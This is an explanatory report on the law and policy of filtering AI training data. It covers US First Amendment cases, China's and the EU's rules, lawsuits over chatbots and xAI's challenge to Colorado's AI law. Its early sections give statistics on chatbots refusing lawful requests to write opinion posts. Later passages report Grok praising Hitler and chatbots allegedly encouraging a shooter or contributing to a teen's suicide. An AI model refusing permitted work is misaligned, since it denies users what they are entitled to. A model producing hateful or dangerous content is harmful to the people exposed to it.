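For the 2024 study, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama read the policies of six chatbots and gave each chatbot 28 requests. Ten asked for the arguments behind a disputed view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one side. The researchers chose lawful opinions, some popular. In a 2023 poll, for example, 69% of Americans said transgender athletes should compete only on teams that match their birth gender.

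The researchers discarded one chatbot's answers as unreliable. The other five fulfilled 94% of requests for arguments but only 39% of requests for posts. On some subjects they generally wrote for one side but not the other. None of the six companies specified in its policies exactly which groups its hate-speech rules protected.

In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech gave 64 requests to each of eight newer models. The table shows the percentage each model accepted, with 2024 results for older models from the same company.

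| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All, 2025 | All, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Llama 4 | 100 | 93 | 95 | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100 | 93 | 95 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 85 | 91 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 68 | 80 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79 | 80 | 80 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 58 | 73 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75 | 40 | 53 | – |

The sets of requests differed, so the improvement since 2024 is approximate. The researchers also made each request only once and only in English. But the increases for Google and Anthropic are too large to dismiss.

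Claude Sonnet 4 could list the arguments every time but declined to write 42% of the posts. A model that can explain a position has learned enough to write a short post about it, so most of those refusals almost certainly came from post-training or another safeguard rather than from missing training data.

The Future of Free Speech also ranked the models on 27 questions about their "free-speech culture". Grok 4 came first with 65% of the available points.

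The researchers began sending their requests seven weeks after Grok praised Hitler on X. But they asked about lawful controversies, so they could not have detected that kind of failure. xAI had no hate-speech rule and scored 11 out of 16 for its terms and policies, more than any other company. Companies therefore seem to score well for having few rules as well as for having clear ones. Of the seven companies with hate-speech rules, only Mistral listed the protected groups precisely.

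### China's rules on training data

In China, the state tells companies what to filter. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, requires companies to check a random sample from a source, such as a website or an existing dataset, before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. After collecting the data, the company must check again and then filter all of it with methods such as keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

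Suppose 600 of a news site's 10,000 articles break the rules. A company that measures this 6% rate accurately cannot use any of the site, including the 9,400 articles that the rules allow. If only 400 break the rules, the company may use the site but has to filter out those 400.

The standard's 29 relevant risks include ethnic hatred and discrimination by belief, gender or age, which many Western filters also target. Others are inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability. Copyright infringement and invasion of privacy count too, so the 5% limit covers more than opinions.

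The standard describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for finding such content. It also limits refusals. A chatbot must decline obviously extreme questions but answer all others, and companies should test it on at least 500 questions it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history.

The standard builds on the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In Digital Watch's translation, Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination when they select training data. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the 2023 training-data duties apply alongside newer rules for human-like chatbots, which took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

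It is unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. Bit Wise explains in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft was formally a recommendation but might become binding in practice, because companies use it when they apply for permission to launch a chatbot. Companies run the required tests themselves, and some may hide data that breaks the rules. But the authorities also run their own tests, and provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the draft required.

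Alibaba asked in 2024 for looser control of training data and more reliance on restricting outputs. Its request resembles the general engineering case for light filtering. Under this approach, a model may contain information that its developer blocks from its outputs. A commenter on Bit Wise's article described DeepSeek starting to answer a forbidden question and then deleting the answer.

### What the resulting models do

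In the 2025 test, only DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models refused to list arguments, and every refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as Taiwan, the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers ran Alibaba's model through a Google service, so its refusals probably came from the model itself rather than a guardrail on Alibaba's website. Post-training could still have caused them, and the test can't separate its effect from that of filtered data.

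PEN America describes a 2021 study in which researchers at the University of California San Diego compared language models trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with models trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship. The Wikipedia models were more likely to associate "democracy" with "stability", while the Baidu models were more likely to associate it with "chaos". The two encyclopedias also have different writers, so censorship may not explain the whole difference. But the study supports the worry that government censorship of training data can affect a model even if no one instructs it to refuse requests.

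Such effects may extend beyond Chinese companies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, leaves open whether the companies intended this. One possible cause is that people living under those governments publish less criticism, so models have less of it to learn from.

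### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not list opinions that developers must remove or set an equivalent of the 5% limit. Its main duty on biased data applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not normally to general-purpose chatbots. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take measures against any they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, so a provider may have to add text instead of deleting it.

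Companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They use the European Commission's template to describe how they removed illegal content, but it does not set how much they must remove. The summary gives outsiders some of the information they need to criticise a filter, though far less than the full dataset would.

The Future of Free Speech ranked six jurisdictions by how well they protect speech in generative AI, placing the United States first, the EU a close second and China last. Its main concerns about the EU were broad hate-speech laws and the AI Act's poorly defined "systemic risk" provisions. A company unsure what those provisions cover may filter more than they require, and a short public summary might not reveal the extra filtering.

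## Does the First Amendment protect a developer's choice of training data?

China and the EU regulate training data directly. An American government that tried this would probably face a First Amendment lawsuit, and the outcome would depend partly on whether choosing training data counts as speech. If it does, the government would have to justify overriding the developer's choice; otherwise, it could regulate training data about as freely as it regulates the ingredients of paint. No US court is known to have decided the question, so lawyers argue from cases about newspapers, parades and social media, and from a few early lawsuits over what chatbots wrote.

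### Newspapers, parades and social media feeds

The argument for protection starts with editorial discretion, a speaker's freedom to choose what to include in or leave out of a compilation of speech. The leading case is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). A Florida law required newspapers that criticised a political candidate to print the candidate's reply. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with editors' choice of what to print.

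In *Hurley* (1995), the Court applied the same principle to people who merely compile other people's speech. The organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston let in almost anyone but turned away a gay and lesbian group. Massachusetts wanted to make them admit the group, but the Court unanimously held that the state could not, because every group in a parade affects the parade's message.

The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) goes through these two decisions and four related ones.

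| Case | Who objected | What the government required | Did the government win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tornillo*, 1974 | A newspaper | Printing replies from candidates | No |
| *PruneYard*, 1980 | A shopping mall | Letting people hand out leaflets | Yes |
| *PG&E*, 1986 | A utility that sent a newsletter with its bills | Including a consumer group's material | No |
| *Turner*, 1994 and 1997 | Cable companies | Carrying local television stations | Yes |
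| *Hurley*, 1995 | Parade organisers | Admitting a gay and lesbian group | No |
| *FAIR*, 2006 | Law schools | Letting the military recruit on campus | Yes |

The mall and the law schools lost because letting people in did not express anything. The cable companies were expressing something by choosing channels, but they still lost because the government wanted to keep local stations in business, not to change the mix of opinions on television. A law can therefore override a choice that counts as speech if the government has a good enough reason unrelated to the opinions expressed.

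*Moody* concerned laws in Texas and Florida. The Texas law barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The state's lawyer said that a platform could delete every post about al-Qaeda but could not delete just the posts in favour of it. The majority wrote that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their content standards to their main feeds, and that Texas probably could not enforce its law against those choices.

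Much of this reasoning would help an AI developer. Facebook accepts nearly everything its users post, but the majority compared it to the organisers in *Hurley*, who welcomed almost everyone and still had the right to reject a few messages. The majority also said it didn't matter whether anyone would mistake a user's post for Facebook's own opinion. Texas complained that a few powerful companies were silencing conservatives, and the majority answered that a government may not change private speech to achieve a better balance of opinion. The judges in *Tornillo* had some sympathy with a similar complaint about media empires but still ruled for the newspaper.

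The opinion is a weaker precedent than it sounds. The Court sent both laws back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered, without striking either down. Justice Thomas called the discussion of feeds unnecessary to the decision. The privacy group EPIC reads the majority's view narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*. It thinks most of the justices agreed about only one activity, removing or demoting posts that break a platform's own content rules. On this reading, a developer with a written policy on hate speech has a much stronger First Amendment claim than one who uses whatever data produces the best test scores.

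### From a feed to a training set

Under this argument, choosing which of other people's texts to include in a collection is expression, even if the chooser leaves out very little. A training set is such a collection, and a developer who filters it for hate speech leaves out some texts because of their content. Filtering would therefore be expression, and a government that ordered the developer to put the texts back would be interfering with speech.

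In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) defends this view. He argues that an AI company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets post-training goals and builds guardrails, and that these choices are as expressive as a newspaper editor's. His main reason is that a model tends to reproduce the range of views in its training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, takes a similar position in a joint brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology. EFF describes a chain of human expressive decisions, from selecting training data to writing the system prompt.

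Barthold also argues that the organisers in *Hurley* would have had the same rights if they had let everyone march. That argument would also cover developers who deliberately leave toxic text in their training data, as Meta did with Llama 2.

The factual premise is partly right. Feng and colleagues changed small models' political answers by training them on partisan text. But a finished chatbot's answers also depend heavily on post-training, and the best examples from Barthold and EFF concern a chatbot's output more than its training data. EFF describes raters who reward answers that accept the scientific consensus on climate change. Barthold cites the 2024 scandal over Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, but he does not trace this to the training data. Deciding how a chatbot should answer a question about the climate looks a lot like editing, more so than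 choosing which billion web pages it should learn English from.

The comparison with editors is also imperfect because a chatbot's users never see the training data. People who read a newspaper, watch a parade or scroll through a feed see what its editor, organizer or platform selected. Chatbot users see new text, and usually can't tell which documents influenced it or what the developer left out. The majority in *Moody* wrote about presenting a compilation to an audience, which a company doesn't do if it keeps its dataset secret.

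An editor can read a page before it is printed, but a developer doesn't know in advance what the model will write. For example, nobody at OpenAI chose, or presumably wanted, ChatGPT's false claim about Lemley and trade secrets.

The developer knows what the filter is for, but the public doesn't see the filtered data, only the chatbot's answers, which the developer doesn't know in advance. So it is hard to find a point at which somebody knowingly puts a message in front of an audience, as a newspaper editor does.

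Barthold argues that the First Amendment can protect a work even if its maker can't foresee everything in it. Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and nobody knows every opinion in a large library, but the First Amendment surely protects both the paintings and the library. He thinks it is enough that a human made some choice along the way and that the end product is expressive. The library is the closer comparison because training data is also a collection, but library visitors can read the books, while chatbot users usually can't inspect the training data.

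Another possible reply is that choosing training data is preparation for speech. A law that stopped a journalist from reading extremist pamphlets before writing about extremism would clearly threaten free speech, even though readers never see what the journalist reads. For this argument to work, a court would have to accept that restricting what a model learns from is comparable to restricting what a journalist reads. That comparison seems more plausible for a developer trying to build a chatbot with a particular outlook than for one who just wants it to work.

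A developer who publishes a dataset has a simpler First Amendment case. Public datasets such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu resemble very large anthologies that anyone can read. Companies that hide their training data have a weaker claim to be compilers, though they may be the most eager to keep governments away from that data.

Courts would probably also look at each step of filtering separately. In *Moody*, the majority said an organisation can express itself in one activity and not in another, and Justices Barrett and Jackson both wanted judges to examine how each function works. Ai2 discarded most web pages for Olmo 3 for reasons such as length, spam or duplication, and it would be hard to call deleting a duplicate page an expression of opinion. A developer who removes pages because they promote hatred has judged their message, much as Facebook does. Quality filters are somewhere in between, since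 preferring text that resembles Wikipedia is partly a judgement about what is worth reading and partly a way to remove shopping pages.

### Justice Barrett's questions about AI

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody* and wrote a separate opinion about algorithms. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and create an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects their decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform whose owners simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether a human being has chosen to exclude a point of view if a large language model determines what is hateful, but did not answer the question.

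Barrett was writing about social media, but some developers now filter training data in nearly the way she described. How much a human has decided depends on the method:

- **Word lists.** People chose every word on C4's list, but for a different purpose, and it removed many pages that nobody had decided to exclude.
- **Toxicity classifiers.** The developer chooses the threshold, but may know little about what the raters behind the classifier considered toxic.
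- **Language models as judges.** Mendu and colleagues gave GPT-4o written definitions, so the model was applying a human standard, if imperfectly. A developer who asked a model only to "remove hateful pages" would be in the position that worried Barrett.

A developer who wants constitutional protection therefore has good reason to write down what it excludes and to check a sample of what the filter removed, because doing so would be strong evidence that a person chose what to exclude.

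Barrett also raised foreign ownership. Foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a law that overrides decisions by a platform's foreign executives might not face the usual scrutiny, even if the platform employs Americans to write its algorithms. The same doubt would apply to training data chosen by Alibaba or DeepSeek in China.

Her doubts could matter in a future case about AI. Jackson, Thomas and Alito were all unwilling to go as far as the majority in discussing the feeds, so Barrett's vote could decide the outcome. Lower courts have already begun to cite her, and Barthold lists three decisions from 2025 in which he thinks judges treated her questions as conclusions.

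### The public's right to receive information

A company may be able to invoke the First Amendment without being the speaker, because the amendment also protects people who want to read or hear something. One of Barthold's best examples is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review* without having to ask. The Supreme Court ruled for him because the law limited his First Amendment rights as the addressee, so the Court didn't have to decide whether the magazine's publishers in China had any.

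In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the stronger case for protecting chatbot output rests on the rights of users. They accept that an AI program has no rights of its own and that its creators may have some. Barthold agrees that the best argument starts with listeners' rights. EFF adds that people can have a right to receive speech even if the speaker had no right to say it.

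The argument avoids the problem of foresight. Barthold thinks a text's effect on the reader is what counts, and a reader can learn from a text or argue with it whether or not anyone planned it.

To cover training data, the argument must extend from what people read to what happens before they read it. *Smith v. California* (1959) may support that extension. A Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted because his shop contained an obscene book. The Supreme Court struck down the city's rule because booksellers held responsible for the contents of every book would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones too. Barthold argues that pressure on AI companies has the same effect. If a law made developers delete lawful but hateful text, and their models could then no longer explain what extremists believe, users would lose information they had a right to receive.

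But a court might ask for proof that users would lose anything. Strict filters make small models worse at recognising hate speech, but nobody has shown that a light filter noticeably changes what a large chatbot can tell its users.

The right to receive information is also a much better argument against a law that forces developers to remove texts from training data than against one that forces them to include texts, since users who get access to more views have no obvious complaint. A developer who objected to being told to include neo-Nazi forums would have to rely on *Tornillo* and *Hurley*.

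Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as merely completing someone else's right to speak, and that *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which it protected a man who kept obscene films at home, was partly about privacy. Opponents of protection for AI build on the first point, because if there is no speaker, there may be nothing to complete.

### Can there be speech that nobody meant?

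Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that the First Amendment protects only what a human being intends to express. In their view, a student's black armband was protected speech because the student wore it to protest against the Vietnam War, while a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor expresses nothing. Similarly, if somebody accidentally spills paint on a piece of paper, a police officer can throw the paper away without censoring anyone.

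On their account, a chatbot's answer is closer to the spilled paint than to a painting, because the model has no intentions and its developers don't know which words it will produce. So users have no right to receive the answer either, just as a walker who finds a profound message in the shape of a rock has no right to stop the city from removing it.

Atkinson and colleagues accept a test called "speech certainty", which Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy proposed in a 2025 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Under this test, speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. Atkinson and colleagues would also require the speaker to be human, sentient and self-aware.

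An AI company would probably fail the speech-certainty test for its chatbot's answers, but its choice of training data is a harder case. No one at Ai2 has read all of its training data, just as no one at Facebook has read every post in its feeds. If the test requires speakers to know every item, it is difficult to reconcile with *Moody*. If they only need to know the rule for selecting items, a developer with a clear definition of hate speech knows its rule as well as Facebook does.

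Atkinson and colleagues also observe that no large AI company has claimed its models' output as its own speech. Google, for example, tells business customers that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views. Companies have good reason to include such notices, since they might have to defend the output in court if they called it their own. The notices weaken a company's argument that it is the speaker, but they have less effect on the argument that it is an editor, since a newspaper can print letters it disagrees with.

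Atkinson and colleagues concede that developers may make "opinionated decisions" about which training data to include, but argue that the model merely represents these decisions and has no agency of its own. Supporters of First Amendment protection could accept all of this and still argue for protection, because the majority in *Moody* protected the opinionated decisions behind a news feed, which has no agency either.

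Atkinson and colleagues make a better argument in a footnote. They write that an insignificant filter should not turn everything a model produces into protected speech, because any company could then get full protection by blocking a few words. This is a sound reason not to treat all of a chatbot's answers as its developer's speech just because it has a hate-speech filter, but it doesn't show that the government may decide what the filter removes.

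Some people argue that a model is speech because computer code is. In *Junger v. Daley*, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the government was regulating what the code did, so the court applied only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest by closely related means. Atkinson and colleagues reply that models are not made of code. The case is useful mainly to a developer who wants to publish a filter's code, and it provides little help in deciding whether running the filter is speech.

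Part of the disagreement is about consequences. Atkinson and colleagues fear that courts would block licensing and safety rules for a very powerful technology, and point out that fire, electricity, the steam engine and the printing press have no First Amendment protection. The printing press is a poor example, because the amendment mentions freedom of the press. Barthold fears that a government free of the First Amendment could dictate what chatbots say about history or politics, as China's government does. Both dangers are real, but they support opposite rules, so a judge can't settle the question just by asking which rule would be safer.

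According to a transcript from the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, said on a September 2026 panel that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, and that it would be wrong to treat either everything or nothing as speech. For training data, this view is more convincing than either extreme because it lets a court protect a developer's policy on hate speech without treating the removal of duplicates as expression.

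### Has editorial freedom gone too far?

In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) makes a different criticism, accepting that AI companies have a strong case under current law but objecting to the law itself. Mei concludes that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content, even if it is harmful, and probably protects platforms' moderation decisions too. One reason Mei gives is that people design, train and prompt these systems, so denying protection would ignore their involvement.

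According to Mei, the Supreme Court's earlier decisions mainly protected the free circulation of information, for example by keeping public forums open, but since the 1970s the Court has increasingly protected editors' control over what they publish. Companies can now use the First Amendment against laws meant to protect children or elections, and Mei fears that the amendment is turning into "a generalized veto on governance itself".

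Suppose one company's chatbot became most people's main source of political information, and its developer had removed nearly everything written by one side from the training data. Someone who cares most about circulation would see a law requiring the developer to restore the missing texts as a gain for free speech, while someone who cares most about editorial control would see it as repeating the mistake of the Florida law struck down in *Tornillo*.

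Mei wants scholars to rebuild free-speech theory to address concentrated power over communication. This is a proposal to change the law, so a trial judge could not use it to get around *Moody*. If courts weakened editorial rights, governments that punish speech would also be among the first to gain the power to correct a company's dataset. Mei's own introduction gives an example, describing how the Trump administration barred the Associated Press from events over its choice of words and tried to deport lawful immigrants for online speech.

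### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. The 14-year-old from Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. They argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive the characters' messages.

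In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. She noted that the chatbot itself had no rights, citing a case in which the owners of a talking cat had tried to invoke the cat's freedom of speech.

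The company still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" so early in the case that it was. The defendants had compared the characters to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment can protect, but she thought they had not explained the resemblance or why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She found Barrett's opinion instructive and thought the output seemed closer to that of the AI tool Barrett had described than to that of an algorithm carrying out a human decision.

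That use of Barrett's opinion is questionable, because she asked about a tool that deletes other people's posts, without answering, while Character.AI's model writes new text. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says in its subtitle that the ruling "misses the mark", and Barthold thinks it contradicts law and logic. However, Conway only declined to end the case before anyone had gathered evidence, when she had to treat the mother's allegations as true, and did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* fairly calls this a "punt".

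Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The claims that went ahead included product liability. Courts generally don't treat ideas as products, but Conway noted that Garcia was also complaining about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages.

A future plaintiff might try to describe training data as part of a chatbot's design in the same way. Training data would be harder to separate from speech than an age check, because the plaintiff would be objecting to what the model learned to say from it. Barthold similarly argues that even if chatbots are products, so are books, and a disturbing message doesn't make a book defective.

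FIRE, a free-speech group, asked Conway in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let a higher court consider the question early. EFF reports that she declined at that time. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Conway's discussion of the First Amendment was about the characters' output. She didn't consider whether the company had expressed anything by choosing what to train its model on.

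### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several families are also suing OpenAI, and one of these cases may produce a clearer ruling. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

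In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a different wrongful-death suit, over two deaths. The decision concerned overlap with cases in state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, could also raise the free-speech question.

None of the reported rulings in these cases settles whether ChatGPT's answers are speech, and none concerns OpenAI's choice of training data. If courts hold that a chatbot's answers are protected, they will probably be suspicious of any law that controls the training data in order to control the answers. If they hold that the answers are not protected, a developer could still argue that excluding texts from a collection expresses a view. That argument would be strongest if the developer had published both the collection and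 its rule for excluding texts.

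## Could a US government require filtering, or forbid it?

Even if choosing training data is speech, a government can sometimes override the choice, as Congress did with the cable companies in *Turner*. Whether it can depends largely on how it writes the law. No American government is known to have passed a law ordering developers to remove hate speech from training data, so this section begins with a hypothetical one.

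### A law requiring developers to remove hate speech

Suppose a state bars developers from training chatbots on text that demeans people because of their race, religion, nationality or sex. A developer sues, and the state's lawyers look for an argument that the First Amendment doesn't block the law.

The First Amendment generally protects hate speech, so a government couldn't defend a filtering requirement just by saying that it targets hate speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), teenagers had burned a cross in a Black family's yard, and the city prosecuted one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, religion or gender. All nine justices agreed that the ordinance was unconstitutional. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the government had refused to register the name of an Asian American rock band, The Slants, as a trademark, because federal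 law barred names that disparage people. The band had chosen the slur to reclaim it, and won without a dissent.

Some hateful speech is unprotected for other reasons. A state may punish incitement, which since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) has meant speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to succeed. It may also punish true threats, in which somebody expresses a serious intention to hurt a person or group. But whether speech falls into either category depends on who says it to whom, and when, and a dataset preserves little of that. A post urging a crowd to attack a mosque that night may have been incitement in 2016, but nobody is about to act on it when a developer trains a model on it ten years later.

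One old precedent supports the state. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a man who had handed out racist leaflets in Chicago. It relied on a theory of group libel much like Waldron's. The Court has never formally overruled the case, but it has since made libel far harder to prove, and a state that relied on *Beauharnais* today would be unlikely to win.

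The statute's worst problem is that it discriminates by viewpoint. A developer could keep a page that praises immigrants but would have to delete one that calls them parasites. St. Paul's ordinance failed for this kind of reason, even though the Court accepted that it covered only fighting words, which a city may ban altogether. The ordinance would have let someone arguing for racial tolerance use fighting words against a bigot, but not let the bigot reply in kind. Protecting every group equally doesn't solve this, because when the government tried that defence in *Matal*, the Court answered that giving offence is a viewpoint.

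The state would have to pass strict scrutiny. It could claim a compelling interest in preventing discrimination, which courts have accepted in cases about jobs and clubs. It would also need evidence that removing text from training data serves that interest. In *Brown* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies didn't show that the games caused harm. Similarly, nobody has shown that filtering hate speech out of training data makes the finished chatbot discriminate less.

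The law must also be narrowly tailored, and a developer could argue on two grounds that this one is not. First, output checks reduced toxic text more than strict filters did, so the state would have trouble explaining why it needed to regulate the training data. Second, a developer facing a fine for every hateful page would set its filter's threshold very low and lose a great deal of harmless text. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Smith v. California* because it gave booksellers the same incentive.

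### Could the state say that it regulates a product?

The best defence of the statute is that training is conduct rather than speech. The argument would be that computers adjust billions of numbers, nobody reads the text, and the state is setting a standard for an industrial input. If a court agreed, the state would need only a rational reason for the law.

*R.A.V.* contains a good answer to the conduct argument. The Court explained that a city may punish someone who burns a flag under a ban on outdoor fires, but not under a ban on dishonouring the flag. A limit on the electricity that developers use for training would resemble the ban on fires. The imaginary statute resembles the ban on dishonouring the flag, because an official can't tell whether a developer has broken it without reading the texts and judging what they express. Calling the data a raw material doesn't help much either, since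 in 1983 the Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Colorado unsuccessfully made a version of the conduct argument when it said that it was regulating a treatment.

A more promising approach is to regulate what people do with the product rather than the data used to train it. Civil-rights law often restricts words in this way. An employer can't put up a sign reading "White applicants only", because the sign is part of refusing to hire people of other races. In *R.A.V.*, the Court accepted for much the same reason that sexually insulting words at work can violate the law against sex discrimination.

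How a state words its law therefore matters a great deal:

| Imagined law | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Remove text that demeans a racial or religious group | Strict scrutiny for discriminating by viewpoint; very likely invalid |
| Remove all text about race or religion | Strict scrutiny for singling out subjects, though it takes no side; very likely invalid |
| Remove private people's medical records | A better chance, because the aim is privacy |
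| Do not use a chatbot to reject job applicants because of their race | Mainly a rule about hiring; probably valid |

A law about a product's effects can still raise a First Amendment problem if the effect is expression. Minnesota has banned AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

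### A law forbidding developers to filter

The opposite statute would bar developers from excluding a text from training data because of the viewpoint it expresses. Supporters would call this a free-speech law. It is close to the Texas law in *Moody*, but it applies to training sets instead of news feeds. Both laws aim to rebalance private speech, and the *Moody* majority thought the Texas law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny because of that aim.

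The state could reply that a chatbot's users never see the training data, so a developer forced to include neo-Nazi forums isn't forced to show them to anyone. The developer could still use post-training to stop the model from repeating them. The state's case would be stronger if its purpose were unrelated to opinion, as Congress's was in *Turner*, but adding missing conservative pages wouldn't be such a purpose.

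The law would also have the perverse effect of permitting crude filters but prohibiting careful ones. A developer could discard everything about lynching, but could not discard only the pages that celebrate it and keep the histories. The Texas law treats posts about al-Qaeda the same way.

A ban on political filtering would also be hard to enforce. Almost any rule for selecting web pages removes more from one side of some debate, so nearly every developer would break a ban that was based on a filter's effect. If the ban covered only intentional bias, a developer could describe a political filter as a quality filter, and an investigator would have to work out which it was.

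The argument that training data isn't speech applies to both statutes. If it is right, the First Amendment would not stop one state from ordering the removal of racist pages, another from ordering their inclusion, or a third from ordering the removal of pages that criticise its governor. A company that trains one model for the whole country could not obey all three.

### What Colorado required

The real dispute began with a Colorado law that neither required nor forbade filtering. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024, "with reservations". The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people in Colorado from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as *unlawful* differential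 treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability. The companies using the systems had their own duties, including risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

The law addressed training data mainly by requiring a developer to give its business customers documents describing how it had examined its data sources for possible bias and what it had done about any it found. It did not require developers to delete hate speech or any other text. A violation could cost $20,000.

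The legislature first postponed the law from February to June 2026. By then, some of the people who would have to carry it out had criticized it, including Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, who had called it "really problematic".

### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company says that every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive, from selecting training data to writing the system prompt, because those choices carry out its aim of a "maximally truth-seeking" model. Colorado would force it to change them, and so to promote the state's views on fairness and race. Users would lose as well, since they would receive "sanitized" answers. The complaint also includes claims about vagueness, equal protection and the regulation of business outside Colorado.

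Even if choices about training are speech, which is unsettled, xAI still has to show that the law would interfere with them, and its own examples weaken that argument. xAI asserts that *every* way of taking reasonable care means altering the training data, the model's internal workings or its fine-tuning. But the methods it lists from the research literature include changing the system prompt, and it also mentions adding guardrails. By its own account, then, xAI might have complied without touching the training data. In its one example of changing the data, a developer whose data contains "he worked as an engineer" adds "she worked as an engineer" and deletes nothing.

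The complaint has little to say about Grok's data in particular. xAI even calls the details of how Grok is designed irrelevant to the case. Its best evidence of editorial choice comes from the published system prompt for Grok 4.1, which tells the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. (A very similar line was in Grok's prompt shortly before it praised Hitler.)

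xAI offers the differences between chatbots as further proof that developers express themselves. Some of these are persuasive, such as the Chinese models' answers about Taiwan. Others are not. Asked whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to get petrol for a car, Grok said to drive, and three rival chatbots said to walk. xAI sees a hint of "eco-bias" in the rivals. A simpler explanation is that they forgot that the car has to be there.

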